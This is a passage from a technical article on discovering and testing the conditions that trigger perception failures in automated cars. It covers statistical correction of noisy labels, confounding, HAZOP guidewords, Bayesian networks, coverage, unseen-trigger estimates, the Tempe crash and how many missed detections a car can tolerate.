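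c = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

A hypothesis passes if errors become more frequent as c rises. "Very distant cars" failed because the trend was inconsistent. "Cars occluded severely by trees" remained undecided because it had too few examples.

Evaluating one object at a time would suit the example car, because a sentence about the whole image mostly describes the street. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the ten best matches were correct when the model evaluated individual faces, compared with six when it evaluated whole images. Across the whole detection benchmark, 73% of the ten best matches were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The benchmark is cleaner than a real test set, because three researchers defined the error slices and the team replaced all errors outside those slices with correct answers.

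### Failure taxonomies from robot logs and crash videos

Recordings of a deployed system's failures come with no prepared list of conditions. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a way to sort them. Software keeps the moment of failure and the frames before and after it that differ noticeably from one another. A vision-language model then describes what happened and suggests a cause. A language model groups these explanations several times, with the instructions worded differently each time. It then merges the results into one set of categories and assigns each recording to the categories that fit.

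They applied this to kitchen robots, indoor navigation and dashcam videos of car crashes. Only the kitchen recordings came with causes written by experts. Another language model judged that the suggested cause agreed with the expert's in 76% of 100 simulated failures and 57% of 30 real ones. The system also received the robot's task and plan of action, so it may do worse on a log that contains only video.

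A dashcam video from the example car would show that the car hit the man but not whether the network drew a box around him. Engineers would need to record the network's output too, or a late detection and a braking fault could end up in the same category. As with clusters of failed images, the size of a category gives only its share of the failures. To calculate a failure rate, engineers also need recordings of uneventful drives.

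Vision-language models can also help locate an error inside the network. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) divided an image classifier into an encoder, which extracts features, and a head, which chooses the class. They learned a formula that converts the encoder's features into CLIP's embedding space. They attributed an error to the head if CLIP could name the right class from the converted features, and to the encoder if it could not. By this test, about 60% of the misclassifications came from the head and 40% from the encoder. The test requires an accurate conversion and works only on images that CLIP itself classifies correctly.

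Hu and colleagues also compared which concepts CLIP found in correctly and wrongly classified images, for example whether a truck seemed more "metallic" than "eared". This comparison shows which concepts the network represents badly, but the study's ten classes were everyday objects and animals, which filled much more of the picture than a distant pedestrian would.

### From "common in rain" to "caused by rain"

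Suppose one of these methods reports that the example car's network misses pedestrians more often in rain. The engineers can conclude that rain causes the extra misses only if the labels are right, the difference is not due to chance, and nothing else about the rainy images explains it.

Labels from a vision-language model are often wrong. Csurka and colleagues applied a sentence to an image only if two models agreed that it fit. On a set with known answers, this method accepted 38% of true sentences and 9.5% of false ones. At those rates, if 5% of images showed a condition, only about 17% of the images labelled with that condition would show it. Csurka and colleagues also used these labels to determine which sentences satisfied the scoring rule, so the "Yes" and "No" entries for ACDC are uncertain too.

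Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 labels per attribute by hand. On Cityscapes, CLIP recognised only 23% of the pedestrians in bright clothing, and 35% of those it labelled as wearing dark clothing were not. Such mistakes usually blur a real difference. Let m_D and m_B be the miss rates among people labelled dark and bright, and p_D and p_B the shares of those labels that are correct. The corrected miss rate for dark clothing is

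m = (m_D · p_B − m_B · (1 − p_D)) / (p_D + p_B − 1)

With the Cityscapes values of 0.65 for p_D and 0.85 for p_B, and invented observed miss rates of 20% for dark clothing and 10% for bright clothing, the corrected rates are 27% and 7%. The true difference is therefore 20 percentage points, twice the observed difference.

The formula assumes that the network is no more likely to miss a person whom CLIP has mislabelled. But CLIP and the network could easily both fail on a blurred figure in the dark, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption does not always hold. If the formula's denominator is close to zero, the labels contain almost no information and the group should be discarded. Before this check, the top-ranked group in the celebrity portraits was people with hats and pale skin. The check removed that group because CLIP could not recognise pale skin reliably. The remaining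 top groups all involved hats.

A small group's average is more likely to fall below the limit by chance, and the formula for S* sets no minimum number of images. If a sentence has nothing to do with the network's performance, the average over 100 independent images will still fall below the limit about 2% of the time. With 25 images this happens 16% of the time, and with five images about a third of the time.

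Testing more attributes produces more false alarms. If none of 148 sentences were related to failure, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about seven of them. Testing combinations of attributes adds more tests, and so more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that combines tags. The earlier method reported 3,666 slices, of which only 36% were related to a failure pattern the experts had defined. Zhang and colleagues' method reported 102 slices, of which 74% were related to such a pattern.

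The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Engineers calculate a p-value for each of the m attributes, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the attribute were irrelevant. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last position k at which

p_k ≤ (k / m) · q

where q is the share of false alarms they will accept. They keep the first k attributes. With 148 attributes and q = 5%, a single finding would need a p-value of at most 0.00034.

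Zhang and colleagues report that a version of their method based on rank correlation remains stable under this correction. Their standard version is more vulnerable to chance because it calculates the trend in many overlapping groups, some with as few as five objects, and keeps the steepest one.

### Rain and night

Even a large, correctly labelled difference may be due to a confounder, a condition that affects the failures and also tends to accompany the suspected cause. In the invented example below, most of the rainy recordings were made at night. The table shows how many pedestrians the example car's network missed.

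| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Day | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Total | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

The network misses 20% of pedestrians at night and 5% by day, whether or not it is raining. Its overall miss rate is twice as high in rain only because a larger share of the pedestrians in rain appear in night images. Adding training images of dry nights might therefore help, but adding more rainy days would not.

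Comparing rainy nights with dry nights, and rainy days with dry days, is a simple matched comparison. To get a single figure, engineers average the differences:

Δ = Σ_z w_z · (r_rain,z − r_dry,z)

Here z is day or night, r is the miss rate, and w_z is the weight given to each value of z. In the table, Δ is zero for any weights.

Suppose the network missed 240 people on rainy nights instead of 160, perhaps because the wet road reflected other cars' headlights. The overall miss rates would be 25% in rain and 8% in dry weather, a difference of 17 points. The matched difference would be 10 points at night and zero by day, which averages to 5 points with equal weights. The potential triggering condition would be rain at night, and the average over day and night would understate the effect of rain at night.

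Comparisons of real images need to match more than the time of day. A rainy image and its dry counterpart should show a person at a similar distance, in similar clothing, on a similar street. Matching cannot account for conditions that nobody recorded. It also fails if the data lack one of the combinations being compared. If every rainy drive took place at night, no calculation can separate the effect of rain from that of darkness.

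Matching on too many factors can hide a real effect. People open umbrellas because it rains, and an umbrella may block the camera's view of the head and shoulders. If engineers compare only people without umbrellas, they remove one of the ways rain causes misses. They can use that comparison to test whether drops and reflections matter by themselves, but not to judge how dangerous rain is overall.

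### Changing only the named condition

An experiment avoids much of this difficulty because the engineers decide when the condition is present. Kidd and Spivey, for example, changed a mannequin's clothing under controlled lighting. Engineers can also use an image generator to add rain to photographs of dry scenes, or remove it from rainy ones, and run the network again.

The editing itself may cause failures. Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that generated test images can introduce a bias because they differ from the images the network normally receives. A control edit, which passes the picture through the same generator without adding rain, helps to measure this effect. Suppose the network finds the pedestrian in 500 dry images. It then misses the pedestrian in 60 of them after the generator adds rain, and in 25 after the control edit. The rain therefore accounts for about 35 misses (7% of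 the images), not all 60 (12%). Engineers must also check that the generator has not painted over the pedestrian, and that it has added everything they mean by rain, such as a wet road as well as streaks in the air.

In a simulator, engineers can change one setting and leave the rest alone, much as SEDE pairs failing images with almost identical passing ones. Software developers have a systematic procedure for this called delta debugging, which repeats a failed test with parts of the input removed until only the parts needed for the failure remain. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common approach.

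Suppose the network misses the man in a simulated scene with rain, darkness, a dark coat and a parked van. The engineers remove the van, then the rain as well, and the network still misses him each time. When they change the dark coat to a white one, the network finds him. They restore the dark coat and switch the scene to daylight, and the network finds him again. In this scene, the failure needs both the dark coat and the darkness.

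The order in which conditions are removed can change which one is identified as the cause. If glare and fog were each enough to hide the man, removing the glare first would leave the failure in place, and the procedure would identify only the fog, or only the glare if the fog were removed first. Engineers should therefore repeat the procedure in a different order.

The same kind of experiment can test whether a perception error causes a crash. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, added errors to the position that a commercial self-driving truck's software received for a car cutting in ahead. Random errors caused no collision in 2,000 simulations, so they used search algorithms to find errors that did. They reduced the errors from 300 of the resulting collisions to three typical patterns. When they applied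 such patterns again, collisions recurred in the same scenario and in similar ones. This is good evidence that the errors cause the simulated crashes. It does not show what would produce such errors on a road, because they based the errors on an assumed accuracy limit rather than measurements from a real sensor.

### Retraining and fresh data

Retraining can provide further evidence about a cause. After identifying "bicycle partially occluded by a person" as a weakness, Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on images that matched the phrase. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images reached 28.6. However, the weighted version also used a different training method, and the study did not test extra weight on an unrelated group of images. The score covers all bicycles, so it does not show whether detection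 of the partly hidden ones improved most.

The simplest protection against chance findings is to test a prediction on data that was not used in the search. Before looking at new recordings, the engineers might write down that the network will miss people in dark coats at dusk at least twice as often as people in light coats at dusk. The new images should come from different drives, since images from the same drive may repeat a coincidence of street, light and pedestrians. The difference in miss rates will usually be smaller in the new images, because the top-ranked attribute in a long list is often there partly by luck.

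Collecting new data does not by itself remove a confounder. If most of next November's rain also falls after dark, the network will again miss more people in rain, and the prediction will come true even if darkness is the cause. The new recordings must therefore include rainy days and dry nights.

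## Triggers that the test set does not contain

Grouping failed images, or searching them for a common description, reveals only triggers that the tests included. If nobody in the test set carries an umbrella, these methods cannot show that the network misses people with umbrellas. To find triggers absent from the tests, engineers have to reason about the car and its surroundings, check which conditions the tests left out, and estimate how much they have not yet seen.

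### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples below are for the car with one camera.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: a person in a light coat crosses on a clear day | Area 4: a person carries a ladder, which nobody has considered but the network can handle |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a person in a dark coat crosses at dusk | Area 3: a situation that nobody has considered and the network cannot handle |

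Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, divide testing of the two hazardous areas into verification for area 2 and validation for area 3. In verification, engineers test the scenarios on their list, especially near the boundary where the system stops coping, and check that their changes have reduced the risk. In validation, they use simulation and randomised scenarios to find situations that nobody anticipated. A hazardous scenario found this way moves to area 2 and, once the engineers have dealt with it, to area 1.

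Engineers can count the scenarios left in area 2, but they have no list of those in area 3. A month of testing without surprises may mean that area 3 is small, or that the tests covered the wrong scenarios. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) calls not knowing that something relevant exists "ontological uncertainty", and concludes that developers of autonomous systems can never completely disregard it in an open environment. ISO 21448 therefore requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that area 3 is empty.

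### Guidewords for perception

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured way for a team of experts to think of things that could go wrong. Chemical engineers developed it in the 1970s. The team takes one part of a system at a time and combines its attributes with short guidewords. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of combining a valve's flow with the guideword "too much". It also notes that the standard method has no guidewords for the tasks of an automated vehicle.

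Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, lists five guidewords that researchers have proposed for perception. Applied to the example car's bounding boxes, they might produce these deviations:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | No box around a person in the road | The car does not brake |
| Non-existent | A box where there is no person | Ghost braking |
| Erroneous | A box in the wrong place | The car treats a person in its path as someone on the pavement |
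| Too large | The box includes the person's shadow | The person seems closer, and the car brakes too early |
| Too small | The box covers only the upper body | The person seems farther away, and the car brakes too late |

If the software estimates distance from the height of the box, a box around only the upper half of a man 40 m away puts him at 80 m.

These entries describe wrong outputs, but not the conditions that cause them. CV-HAZOP, a public catalogue for computer vision, instead applies guidewords to the light sources, the medium the light passes through, the objects, the camera and the algorithm. An entry gives the meaning of a deviation, its consequence and an example, so engineers can check which entries a test set covers.

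For the example car, an entry of this kind could start with the sun as the light source and its position as the attribute. The designers expect the sun to be high or behind the car. The team then applies "other than", one of the general guidewords listed in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), and asks where else the sun could be. It could be low in the sky and directly ahead, so that the pedestrian becomes a dark outline or disappears in the glare. The team records this as "low sun behind the pedestrian".

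### Turning the entry into a test

The entry is still only a potential triggering condition. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers create a test scenario by combining a triggering condition with an operational situation. ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers* gives the steps for doing this in simulation. ASAM is a standards organisation whose OpenSCENARIO format describes traffic scenes for simulators. For the low sun, the steps might look like this:

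1. Describe the moment just before the hazard. A pedestrian steps onto the road with the sun behind him.
2. Remove unnecessary restrictions. The bright light could also be a floodlight or an oncoming headlamp, and the person could be pushing a bicycle.
3. Choose the context, here a dry town street at 50 km/h.
4. Define the hazard so that software can detect it. The car needs about 12 m to stop from 50 km/h at 8 m/s², so the simulator reports a hazard if a person is in the car's path less than 15 m away and the car is not braking.
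5. Add the remaining details, such as buildings and parked cars, and find out which parameters affect the result.
6. Create variants. Five heights of the sun, five horizontal angles and four kinds of clothing give 100 tests.

The engineers also run the same scenes with the sun behind the car. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes this comparison with normal performance as the step that confirms a potential triggering condition. The comparison also shows how low the sun must be before it affects braking. For example, the car might brake in every run with the sun more than 12 degrees above the horizon, but in only half the runs with it below 6 degrees. If the simulator does not reproduce light scattering in the lens and windscreen, the engineers will have to repeat some of the tests on a track when the sun is low.

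### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts with the hazard and works back to its causes, unlike a guideword study, which works out the consequences of a deviation. Engineers write the hazard, such as "car does not brake for a pedestrian", at the top and connect it to possible causes through logic gates. At an OR gate any one cause is enough, and at an AND gate all of them must be present.

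A basic fault tree treats each cause as either present or absent, and usually as independent of the others. Low sun fits badly into this scheme because it makes a miss more likely without making it certain. Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, keeps the tree's structure but converts it into a Bayesian network, in which tables of probabilities replace the gates. An invented table for the example car gives the probability of missing a pedestrian:

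| | Clean windscreen | Dirty windscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Sun high | 1% | 5% |
| Low sun ahead | 10% | 60% |

If low sun and a dirty windscreen are each present in 10% of encounters, independently of each other, the network misses 2.8% of pedestrians overall. The two conditions coincide in only 1% of encounters, but those encounters account for 22% of the misses. Engineers can also calculate backwards from a miss to its possible causes. The probability that the sun was low, given a miss, is

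P(low sun | miss) = (0.09 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.60) / 0.0276 ≈ 54%

When object detection fails, Dai's network gives a 58.72% probability that occlusion is present and a 45.76% probability that adverse weather is. The two sum to more than 100% because both conditions can be present at once. They are not failure rates, and, like the share of wet roads in a cluster of failures, they mean little without knowing how often each condition normally occurs.

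The calculation also covers only the conditions included in the network. If the network leaves out umbrellas, the misses they cause will raise the probabilities of other conditions or appear to have no cause.

### Searching for conditions the experts left out

One way to find a missing condition is to look for recorded failures that the Bayesian network cannot explain. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) modelled the limitations of LiDAR with a structure chosen by experts. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) then tested such a structure against recorded drives.

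The experts first named conditions that might make the system miss a vehicle, such as occlusion, reflections and truncation, where only part of the vehicle is in view. The probabilities came from counts in the training data. For each vehicle in the test data, the method then calculates how unusual the outcome is by comparing its probability with those of the M outcomes in the training data. If L of these are less probable and E are equally probable, the p-value lies between

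p_min = L / (M + 1) and p_max = (L + E + 1) / (M + 1)

In an invented training set of 999 vehicles, the system misses 8 of 799 fully visible vehicles (1%) and 80 of 200 partly hidden ones (40%). If the system misses a fully visible vehicle in a test drive, the p-value is between 0 and 0.009, because no training outcome is less probable than this miss and eight are equally probable. The whole range is below a significance level of 1%, so the miss counts as 1. If the system misses a partly hidden vehicle, the p-value is between 0.008 and 0.089. Only about 2% of that range is below the significance level, so the miss counts as 0.02.

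The method adds up these counts for each scene and flags the scene if the total exceeds the significance level times the number of vehicles. With 20 vehicles the limit is 0.2, so one missed vehicle in full view is enough to flag the scene. Experts then inspect the flagged scenes and either name a condition that the network lacks or attribute the result to chance. If they name one, they add it to the network and repeat the test. A fall in the number of unexplained scenes supports the new condition, but the experts make the final decision.

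The study used about 20,000 data instances, mostly from European motorways, and the opinions of two experts. In his doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) added traffic density to the network as a newly discovered triggering condition. Density may matter partly because vehicles hide one another. Adee and colleagues allow for this by testing whether a new condition affects occlusion as well as misses.

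This improves on a fixed list because the data can show that the list is incomplete. But the network can include a condition only if it occurred in the recordings, someone recognised it, and the data are labelled for it. An unexplained miss may also be a labelling error, as in one of the scenes Adee and colleagues show. Any condition found by searching should have its final check on new drives. Adee lists completeness and rare events among the limitations of the approach.

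### Which combinations the tests have covered

Situation coverage is the share of possible combinations of conditions that the tests include. For the example car, engineers might choose five conditions with four levels each:

- Light: day, low sun, dusk, night
- Weather: dry, rain, fog, snow
- Clothing: dark, light, brightly coloured, reflective
- Posture: standing, walking, running, lying
- Visible part of the body: all, three quarters, half, a quarter

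Five conditions with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A sixth condition would raise the number to 4,096, and ten conditions would give more than a million. If the tests include 256 of the 1,024, coverage is 25%, and the engineers have a list of the 768 missing combinations.

Removing impossible combinations of conditions makes a grid smaller. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes grids of factors that degrade a camera image, such as scratches, heat and poor light. It divides the factors into five groups with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations. Each row of a grid becomes part of a requirement, for example that the system identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 m away under the conditions in that row. Combining every row of every group would give about 81 million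 situations. Keeping the groups separate reduces this to 252 rows, but then no row includes both a scratched lens and low light, because these belong to different groups. The paper reports no experiments.

Another way to limit the number of tests is to cover every pair of levels instead of every full combination. The five conditions have 160 such pairs, and each test covers ten of them. A suitable set of 16 tests can cover all the pairs, but it covers at most a quarter of the 640 combinations of three levels. If the network fails only for a person in dark clothing who is lying on the road at dusk, the tests may well miss the failure.

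Coverage also depends on where engineers set the boundaries between levels. ASAM gives 50 to 150 m as an example range for medium visibility. A test in fog with 140 m visibility covers that level. In that test, a pedestrian 78 m away keeps about 19% of his contrast. At 55 m visibility, which is in the same range, he keeps less than 2%.

ASAM suggests that engineers base their argument on the hypothesis that sufficiently dense coverage of the ODD reveals almost all unknown hazardous situations. It presents no data to support this, and even full coverage of the 1,024 combinations would include no umbrellas. A covered combination may also still be unsafe, because one successful test gives little information about the failure rate. Coverage is most useful for finding gaps, and a high percentage is weak evidence that area 3 is small.

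### Scenarios proposed by language models

Language models can suggest conditions that are missing from the engineers' list, as in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*. Other systems produce complete scenarios, and Hodge and colleagues describe two of them. One turns a written ODD into scenes for the driving simulator CARLA, sometimes with manual corrections. The other, SERA, finds patterns in failure logs and retrieves similar scenarios from a database.

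In their own system, which runs entirely on a laptop, one small language model writes scenarios and a second criticises them. A simulator then runs the revised versions. If the system under test does badly in a scenario, the first model writes similar ones; otherwise, it writes a different kind.

The system under test was a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a round room without hitting obstacles. It sensed its surroundings with seven LiDAR beams and had no camera. Hodge and colleagues compared 512 scenarios from the language models with two random sets of the same size, running each scenario 50 times. The robot completed 82% of the runs in the random set with 1 to 10 obstacles and about 80% in the one with 5 to 10. It succeeded less often and collided more in the language models' scenarios. But these scenarios covered fewer layouts, because the models tended to place obstacles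 in simple patterns along eight directions.

The models' scenarios usually contained the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit despite the instructions. Random scenarios that always contained 10 obstacles and 20 tiles might have caused just as many failures, so the comparison does not show that the models understood what makes a layout difficult. A fair test would include such random scenarios.

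Hodge and colleagues also name a triggering condition, dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point, which they took from the model's descriptions of two of the worst scenarios. In one description, the model also wrote that it had removed some obstacles near the start, yet the robot scored lower and ran out of time more often in that version. To establish the cause, the researchers would have to move the cluster and leave the rest of the layout unchanged. The experiment therefore supports using language models to supplement random tests of this robot, but it does not show that they can find unknown triggers for a camera on a road.

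### Estimating the chance of an unseen trigger

Engineers cannot list the triggers they have not seen, but they can estimate how often they will meet one. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) illustrates the problem with an urn of coloured balls. After n draws, how likely is the next ball to have a new colour? I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed an estimate while breaking the Enigma cipher:

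U ≈ f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of colours seen exactly once. If we pick one of the n balls at random and treat the other n − 1 as the whole sample, the picked ball's colour is new only if it occurs once among the n balls. The chance of picking such a ball is f₁/n.

For the example car, the colours are triggers and the balls are failures in separate encounters. Suppose the engineers have investigated 20 failures:

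| Trigger | Failures |
|---|---|
| Dark coat at dusk | 7 |
| Person partly hidden by a parked vehicle | 5 |
| Low sun behind the pedestrian | 4 |
| Reflective strips | 2 |
| Umbrella | 1 |
| Person kneeling | 1 |

Two triggers occur only once in the 20 failures, so the estimated chance that the next failure has a new trigger is 2/20, or 10%. If the car has one failure every 1,000 km, it will have a failure with a new trigger about once every 10,000 km. The estimate is rough because there are so few failures, and one more trigger seen once would have raised it to 15%. It is also only a total for all unseen triggers, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out. The 10% could come from one fairly common trigger or a thousand rare ones, and the formula does not indicate how dangerous they are.

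The estimate assumes that the failures are independent and come from the same conditions as future driving. Thirty consecutive images of one kneeling person are therefore a single encounter. If the engineers counted each image separately, hardly any trigger would occur exactly once, and the estimate would fall towards zero. An estimate based on summer drives does not cover snow, and scenarios that a search algorithm chose because they cause failures do not represent ordinary traffic.

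The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers define a trigger. It falls if they group the sun, the dusk and the umbrella under "poor visibility", because fewer triggers then occur only once, and rises if they distinguish every kind of coat. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show a similar effect with data from motion sensors worn by two people. As they refined their definitions from 14 states to 78, a larger share of the data fell into states with too few examples. With still finer definitions, about 95% of the data was in states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues weighted each state by its observed frequency, which gives unseen states no weight, so these figures are not Good–Turing estimates. Engineers should settle the definitions before they count, and count each unexplained failure as a separate trigger so that the estimate errs on the cautious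 side.

Software testers use the same formula. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as the discovery of species and estimates the chance that the next test will show something new. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if no test has yet exposed an error, this estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes one, because an error would be something new.

Similar reasoning applies to the grid of 1,024 combinations. If 40 of them occur exactly once in 50,000 independent encounters, about 0.08% of future encounters will involve a new combination. Even if the network missed every pedestrian in those encounters, its overall miss rate would rise by at most 0.08 percentage points. But in a fleet with ten million encounters a year, about 8,000 would involve a new combination.

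### Whether analysts list only what they can imagine

Guideword studies are often criticized for depending on the people who carry them out. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) acknowledges that success depends greatly on the analysts' ability and on how they work together, and that the number of deviations can become unmanageable if the analysts go into too much detail.

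Guidewords help people think of more potential problems than they otherwise would. In a study Hawkins describes, analysts applied seven guidewords to 24 functions of an automated lane-centring system and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. But even a list that long can omit important triggers.

Analysts can also think of a condition and then misjudge it. The guideword "more", applied to the brightness of clothing, suggests reflective strips. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, two of the three cars failed to brake for pedestrians wearing them, although most teams would probably have considered the strips harmless because they make people easier to see. Engineers should therefore test some of the entries they consider harmless.

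Recorded data have gaps too, although they do not depend on imagination in the same way. A test set recorded in June contains no snow, and if the drivers stopped whenever it rained heavily, it contains no heavy rain either. Analysts can easily list both as possible triggers. Language models may be less independent of analysts than they seem, because they learned from what people have written and may overlook the same things.

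Engineers can measure how incomplete their list of triggers is by finishing it before a new series of drives and then checking how many of the triggers found on the road were already on it. If they find 20 triggers and 15 were on the list, they anticipated three quarters of the triggers common enough to appear in those drives. They may have done worse on rarer ones.

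## Which network errors become hazards for the whole system

After engineers find a potential triggering condition, they still need to determine whether the resulting errors can make the car behave dangerously. Counting the errors is not enough, because a network can miss hundreds of distant cars without consequence, while a position error that builds up to a few metres over one second can cause a crash.

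### A car waiting to turn left

Suppose an automated car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the turn takes 5 seconds. The network locates oncoming cars in ten images a second, and software calculates their speed from the change in position. The planner, the software that decides how the car moves, starts the turn if the nearest oncoming car is more than 5 seconds away.

If the network misses an oncoming car 200 m away travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the error is harmless because the car needs more than 14 seconds to arrive. At 60 m, the car needs only 4.3 seconds, so the planner should wait. The table shows how different errors during the preceding second affect the decision.

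| Error in the network's output | Estimated distance | Estimated speed | Estimated arrival | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 m | 13.9 m/s | 4.3 s | Wait |
| Every position 3 m too far away | 63 m | 13.9 m/s | 4.5 s | Wait |
| Error grows by 0.3 m per image, up to 3 m | 63 m | 10.9 m/s | 5.8 s | Turn |
| Car missed in every image | No car | | | Turn |

The constant error averages 3 m and the growing error about 1.7 m. But only the growing error makes the oncoming car seem slower than it is, so only it leads to a crash if the other driver cannot stop. Engineers who compared two networks by average position error could therefore choose the more dangerous one.

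Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, use a left turn to illustrate a set of definitions for such cases. A frame is one input together with the corresponding output, and a misperception is a frame in which the output y differs from the ground truth T(x) for the input x:

y ≠ T(x)

A misperception pattern identifies drives that contain particular misperceptions. For example, FN₂₀ covers every frame with a false negative, or missed object, within 20 m of the car. The pattern 30FN₂₀ covers all drives in which at least 30% of the frames contain such a miss.

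A hazardous misperception pattern consists of a driving scenario and a misperception pattern. The scenario describes a situation, including how other road users react, in which dangerous behaviour by the car would end in a crash. Here, the car is waiting to turn and an oncoming car is too close to stop. The misperception pattern contains all the sequences of misperceptions that would make the car turn anyway. The errors in the last two rows of the table belong to this pattern, but the constant error does not.

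Both parts are necessary, because ten misses in a row do no harm if the car is parked. Separating them also lets specialists in vehicle behaviour describe the scenario without mentioning fog or the colour of the oncoming car. Perception specialists can then study how those conditions affect the network.

The pattern must include every sequence that can cause a crash in the scenario, or the analysis will leave out some of the danger. It may also include harmless sequences, which make the result more pessimistic but not less safe. Salay and colleagues suggest looking for omissions by simulating random drives in the scenario and checking that every drive that ends in a crash contains the pattern.

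### Changing classifications in the Tempe crash

A sequence of errors can be dangerous even if the sensors detect the object throughout. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h.

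The system changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along the neighbouring lane, when she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

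The system did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 22 m from her, and stopping at 7 m/s² would have taken about 26 m. Uber had also programmed the system to delay braking for one second in such situations to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit her at about 63 km/h. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h.

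Some of these errors look minor on their own, such as classifying a woman pushing a bicycle as a bicycle. The changes of classification were dangerous because, with each one, the system discarded the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. A misperception pattern for this system would therefore have to count changes of classification as well as missed objects. Better tracking software could have made the same sequence of classifications much less dangerous. Perception was also only part of the cause. The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone.

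### How many misses the example car can tolerate

For the example car, engineers can calculate how many images in a row the network can miss before a collision becomes unavoidable. Let v be the car's speed, a its deceleration under full braking and d the distance at which the man steps onto the road. The camera takes f images a second, and τ is the delay between the first box and full braking. If the man stays in the car's path, the critical number of consecutive misses is

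N = ⌊f · (d/v − v/(2a) − τ)⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down.

At 70 km/h the car would reach the man, 78 m away, in 4.0 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 24 m to stop, a distance it covers in 1.2 seconds at 70 km/h, so it must start braking within 2.8 seconds. With ten images a second and no delay, the car can still stop after 27 misses but not after 28.

A real car has some delay. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to reach full force, and the software adds 0.2 seconds by waiting for boxes in three consecutive images to avoid ghost braking.

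| Speed | Man steps out at | Deceleration | Delay | Critical number of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 km/h | 78 m | 8 m/s² | None | 28 |
| 70 km/h | 78 m | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 23 |
| 70 km/h | 78 m | 5 m/s² (wet road) | 0.5 s | 16 |
| 50 km/h | 78 m | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 43 |
| 70 km/h | 40 m | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 4 |
| 70 km/h | 30 m | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 0 |

Four misses in a row are harmless if the man steps out at 78 m, but they make a collision unavoidable if he steps out at 40 m. At 30 m, the car hits him even if the network finds him in every image. A fixed limit on consecutive misses, such as ten, would therefore be too strict in some of these situations and too lenient in others.

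The formula counts only the misses before braking begins. That is enough if the software keeps braking once it has started, but if it releases the brakes whenever the box disappears, later misses also lengthen the stopping distance. Suppose the man steps out at 40 m, there is no delay, and the network finds him in every other image, so it never misses him twice in a row. The average deceleration still falls to about 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises to about 47 m, and the car hits him at roughly 27 km/h.

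A limit on consecutive misses would therefore be the wrong requirement for that car. SMIRK's requirement allows at most one miss in five consecutive images, which rules out this kind of alternation, although it applies to only 99% of sequences.

### Reasoning backwards from the vehicle to the network

Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the car parts supplier DENSO extended this reasoning to whole chains of components. Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) replaces the single output insufficiency in the ISO 21448 chain with a sequence of errors over time. Engineers specify how large the errors must be and how long they must last to be dangerous.

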